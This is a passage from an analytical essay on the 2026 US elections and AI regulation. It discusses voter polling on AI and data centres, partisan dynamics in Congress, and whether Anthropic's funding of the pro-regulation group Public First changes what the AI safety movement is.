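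Exit polls suggest the same. In NBC's poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. But people aren't very reliable judges of why they voted as they did, and they can call several issues major. Someone who always votes Democratic may dislike data centres without that changing their vote.

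It is also unclear what these voters want. A family near a planned data centre may object to the noise and the effect on its electricity bill. If the company moves the building 50 miles away, the family gets what it wanted and the company trains the same model. Refusals in enough places could slow AI development, which MIRI wants, but they wouldn't produce any safety tests. Advocates who treat the ballot measures as votes for their own programme are assuming that these voters agree with them, and nobody has checked whether they do.

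The elections may even have made legislation harder in one respect. The 99–1 vote of 2025 succeeded because conservatives disliked the clause as much as Democrats did. Now that Democrats have campaigned against the technology industry, Republicans have a partisan reason to defend it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and the president can veto what passes. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants the new majority to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". His agenda differs greatly from the technical standards and audits that specialists have been drafting, although a committee chairman who needs a bill may well use one of theirs.

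### Is it still the same movement?

Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, gave $40 million to the side that supports regulation, even though supporters can describe the campaign as citizens against an industry. White counts Public First's spending as industry money and describes the contest partly as a split among companies over how they want to be regulated. NDTV Profit, by contrast, groups Amodei with "other AI safety advocates". Both descriptions are defensible, because Anthropic's founders came from the AI safety community and now run a company that the laws would regulate.

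This community has depended on rich patrons before, and earlier ones such as Moskovitz and Thiel also invested in AI companies. Now the patron is itself an AI developer, whereas the Garland Fund, which steered the NAACP toward education, owned no schools.

Anthropic's condition that its gifts stay out of elections limits this influence less than it might seem. If a network has separate budgets for campaign advertising and for research and lobbying, a large gift for research and lobbying lets it ask other donors to concentrate on advertising. Other people still had to pay for the election advertisements, but evidently many were willing to.

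Anthropic could sincerely want regulation and still profit from it, like the firms in the earlier example of four developers. Its executives might support the same bill out of fear for humanity or concern for the company. These motives would lead them to different positions only on rules that would burden Anthropic more than its competitors, or that would stop all developers, as MIRI wants.

Public First's choice of candidates is some evidence of independence. It supported Wiener, whose bill SB 1047 Anthropic had accepted only after asking for changes, and Manny Rutinel, who defeated Evans in Colorado. Rutinel helped write a state law that deals mostly with discrimination by automated systems, a subject safety researchers have often left to others. But Public First looked more like an ordinary lobby protecting an ally when it spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee,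 who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, survive a primary challenge from a progressive.

The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, worked to defeat Republicans as well as Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democratic congressman from California. Its founder, Shaunna Thomas, called siding with the tech industry an "absolute catastrophe". If Anthropic and its competitors ever agree on a weak federal law, the Guardrails Alliance would have no trouble opposing it, while Public First might.

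If a movement is a network, as Diani proposed, one member's funding doesn't change what the movement is. By that standard the AI safety community still exists, and Public First is one of its richer members. MIRI, PauseAI and the university researchers can keep making demands that no company would fund. But the members are no longer equally visible. A legislator who has seen a $15 million advertising campaign will reasonably take its message as the movement's position, whatever a small non-profit like MIRI has published.

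The staff's money creates a problem that will outlast one election. Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public, and some of the engineers who fund safety work are rich because AI companies have become valuable. A law that seriously slowed those companies would reduce what these donors could give. They may accept that, and some have presumably thought it through. The first good evidence will come when Congress considers a strict bill that Anthropic opposes and Public First has to decide whether to spend money on it.
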